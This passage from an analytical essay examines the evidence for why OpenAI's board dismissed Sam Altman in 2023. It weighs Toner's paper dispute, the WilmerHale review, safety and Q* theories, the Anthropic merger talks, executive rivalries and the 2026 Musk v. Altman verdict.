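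Mowshowitz thinks this incident alone justified firing Altman. He argues that a board should fire a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to try to gain control of the board, "pretty much no matter what". That seems right if the lie was deliberate. A board can't oversee a chief executive if its members have to check with one another every time he reports what one of them thinks. However, Mowshowitz also claims that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened, which leaves out the possibility that they sincerely misunderstood something.

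### Did the paper cause the dismissal?

Some early readers thought the dispute over the paper started the whole affair. A commenter under *OpenAI the Battle of the Board*, an online post about the crisis, complained that the New York Times had implied this without saying so. Toner's own account can sound similar. Fortune (2024) summarised her as saying that things came to a head after she published the paper.

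Toner said on the podcast that after the paper appeared, Altman began lying to other directors to push her out, and that this "really damaged our ability to trust him". She placed this in late October 2023, when the directors "were already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him. By her account, the paper led to an incident that confirmed what the directors already suspected, but it did not start their discussion about firing him.

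The main complaints were certainly older than the paper. Murati had written hers down in September 2022, and Sutskever said he had been thinking about his for about a year. The date when the directors began to discuss dismissal is harder to establish. Toner said that their conversations with two executives about Altman were mostly in October, the month the paper came out, so the conversations and the paper's publication may have been only days or weeks apart. Sutskever could not remember when D'Angelo had asked him for supporting screenshots. Toner's word is the main evidence that serious talk of firing Altman came before the quarrel.

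The directors' sworn testimony about their reasons fits Toner's account. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. Toner testified that Altman had manipulated the board's processes, according to The Verge (2026). Several of these complaints would cover the alleged misrepresentation of McCauley, but none would cover the paper itself. The testimony is only moderate support, because both women would naturally prefer to be remembered for acting on dishonesty rather than on a quarrel about a publication.

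The rival explanation is that Toner was protecting her seat. She knew that Altman wanted her out, and within about a month she voted to remove him. Her vote was necessary for a majority. The threat to her position very likely had some effect on how she judged Altman.

But Toner could not fire Altman alone, and the threat to her seat does not explain the other directors' votes. D'Angelo had some reason to fear removal too, because Altman had suggested in April that he step down. Sutskever had no such reason. He thought the paper was close to plainly inappropriate and had supported Toner's departure, but still concluded that Altman should go. Removing Toner would not have been enough to save Altman either, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been a majority of the remaining five directors, provided they acted before anyone filled her seat.

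For the independent directors, a threat to a colleague's seat was also a threat to the board's ability to supervise Altman, so self-interest and duty are difficult to separate here. The incident also mattered to them because they could find out whether McCauley wanted Toner gone by asking her, while they had few ways of checking what Murati told them.

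## Altman's defence, the WilmerHale review and the rival explanations

Altman's defence at the trial was that he and the board had misunderstood each other, and he denied misleading anyone at the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Altman was more specific about how the directors fired him. He said they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. According to Lopatto and Field's record of the trial, he recalled telling them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." He called the episode an "incredible betrayal", ABC7 News reported.

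Altman (2025) had accepted part of the blame sixteen months earlier in his blog post *Reflections*, where he called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wrote that he wished he had done things differently, but did not say which things.

Misunderstanding plausibly explains some of the incidents. The directors could have expected notice of ChatGPT while Altman thought a research release too minor to mention. But misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the GPT-4 Turbo charge, because Murati testified that what he told her was untrue. Altman's complaint about the process is stronger, but it does not show that the charges were false, since a board can treat even a dishonest chief executive unfairly.

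### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale investigated the dismissal with far better access than any journalist had. A special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the firm on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that:

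- Trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and this led to the dismissal.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors thought that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
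- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the directors had given their real reasons in the public statement, which accused Altman of lacking candour. The summary includes no finding on whether he had in fact misled them.

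WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. Conduct mandates removal when a board would fail in its duty by keeping the person on, as it might with a chief executive who had embezzled money. But the bylaws let the board fire Altman without cause, so many kinds of conduct could justify dismissing him without requiring it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the summary of the review as also finding that the board should not have fired Altman, but the summary does not include that finding.

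The finding seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's view that lying about McCauley would by itself require a board to fire a chief executive. Either WilmerHale did not conclude that Altman had deliberately lied about her, or it applied a higher standard for requiring dismissal than Mowshowitz does. The summary does not mention the incident.

OpenAI published nothing from the review beyond this summary, and Gerut noted that it did not explain where the loss of trust came from. Lopatto and Field recorded Zilis's testimony that her main concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She is close to Musk, but her objection is sound, because without the full findings outsiders cannot tell which allegations the lawyers examined or whom they believed.

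There are also doubts about the committee's independence. Taylor and Summers joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have undone that deal. In Heath's extracts, McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director. She also recalled, less certainly, that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described this input as suggestions. None of this shows that anyone influenced the lawyers' findings, and Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

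Altman regained his board seat on the day OpenAI published the summary. The company also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes would help a future board with some of the problems the former directors had described.

### Safety fears and Q*

Five days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve school-level mathematics problems.

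Toner has denied that a breakthrough caused the firing, although one would explain why the directors moved so abruptly and said so little. They also had reason to care about a breakthrough, because they were responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. But none of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed concerns a discovery, and Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for about a year, so he did not need a new result in autumn 2023 to prompt him.

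The directors' own complaints are better evidence for the safety explanation. Three of the six incidents McCauley cited concern safety reviews, which seems to contradict WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause. In a statement to employees on the weekend of the dismissal, the company had likewise ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" (Fortune, 2023).

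The accounts are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews rather than to the models. A hospital's trustees could dismiss a manager for lying about fire inspections even if the building was safe.

Still, "product safety" is a narrow phrase, and worries about Altman's honesty were partly worries about the future. Sutskever testified at trial that Altman's behaviour would not help OpenAI reach "any grand goal", which he said included building safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Safety was probably one reason the directors cared so much about candour, but there is no good evidence that they fired Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous.

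### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Another theory is that the directors acted out of loyalty to effective altruism or sympathy for Anthropic. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, and Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month before the firing. The best evidence is that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic within about two days of firing Altman.

In his deposition, Sutskever said the proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership came up on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He said she told the other directors about it on a board call, and they then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered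 the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

Toner disputed this on X after the deposition became public. In the post, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, she said she was not the one who arranged the call with Anthropic, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' attitudes. But in testimony that jurors heard in 2026, she said the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto and Field. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of an AOL report, adds that OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and that Murati no longer wanted to be interim chief executive.

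The order of events makes it less likely that the directors planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. If they had, they would probably have settled the practical questions before they fired Altman. Instead they appointed Murati, and when that failed they turned to Shear. They also needed the votes of Sutskever, who did not want a merger, and D'Angelo, whose company had no obvious interest in one.

The talks show that at least some directors were willing to consider letting a competitor run OpenAI. This was less outlandish than it would have been at an ordinary company, because OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI risk may have made a merger easier for them to contemplate, but that would explain how they handled the crisis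 more than why they started it.

### A struggle among executives

Sutskever's testimony gives more support to the view that Altman lost a fight with his own executives. Sutskever thought removing him was feasible only once "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which he said happened because other directors left in quick succession. Reuters reported that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Most of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and she became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman.

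Sutskever also had a personal grievance. One episode in the memo concerned Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded him as chief scientist. Sutskever accused Altman of undermining him and setting Pachocki against him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The dispute seems to have been about power as well as honesty.

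However, anyone who sincerely believed that the chief executive lied, and that his friends controlled the board, would have waited for a better moment too. The crisis also put Sutskever's wealth at risk, since he held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to evidence Heath described. Within days, Murati wanted Altman back. The independent directors had no jobs at OpenAI to protect or improve.

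The executives' quarrels help explain when the dismissal happened and where much of the evidence came from. They do not explain why the three independent directors voted for it, unless Sutskever and Murati misled them. But the quarrels make those directors' failure to ask Altman for his side more serious.

### How the board used its power

According to Lopatto and Field, Toner confirmed in her testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to tell their side before the decision. The directors did not look at either man's personnel file or consult Microsoft, other investors or customers. In his memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder of OpenAI, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them.

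Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". At trial he also criticised his colleagues for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED. Some of this criticism applies to him too, since he had sat on the board for years and supplied much of the case against Altman.

The four directors had a good reason to keep their plan secret, because Altman would have kept his job if he had won over any one of them. Sutskever's change of mind three days after the firing shows how easily that could have happened. Instead of firing Altman, they could have put him on leave while a law firm investigated. That would have given him time to lobby them, but it would also have given employees a reason to wait for the result.

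The directors' refusal to give examples after firing Altman is harder to defend. They were probably protecting their sources, since much of the evidence came from Murati, who was then running the company. They may also have feared a lawsuit. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

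Whatever the reason, the directors' silence lost them support they needed. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Lopatto and Field. WIRED reported that Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more directly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time his answer was definitely no.

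Toner's reported remark is defensible as a principle. OpenAI was a charity with a duty to humanity, and such a charity might have to let its company fail. The argument was much weaker in November 2023, because if OpenAI had collapsed, many of its staff would probably have carried on with the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders.

The threat of a mass move to Microsoft is also why Sutskever changed sides. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He described his reversal as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt, Observer reported. A collapse would have cost him a fortune, though he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his shares. He did not withdraw his charges against Altman. His reversal is evidence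 that he thought the dismissal had become too damaging, but it is little evidence of whether the charges were true.

### Whether OpenAI could govern itself

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments need to regulate them. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account of events, cited WilmerHale's finding on safety, and said that in months of close contact they had found Altman forthcoming. Taylor repeated this at the trial, saying Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members", according to WIRED.

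Taylor and Summers's reply is useful evidence about how Altman treated the new board, but it does not address the argument about incentives. Even if a chief executive is candid with directors who support him, self-governance can still fail when the directors want something that investors and employees oppose. The events of November 2023 seem to support Toner and McCauley's argument, because the old board had full legal control and still had to give way within five days. But that board also handled the dismissal badly, so nobody can tell from this episode whether a better-prepared board that published its evidence would have lost too.

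### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit put many of these witnesses under oath, but the verdict of 18 May 2026 did not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman. Musk mainly claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that he had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

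The jury did not decide the merits of Musk's claims. It also made no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors, an allegation that served as evidence about his honesty and was not a claim in the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026), but the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" that Musk had sued too late.
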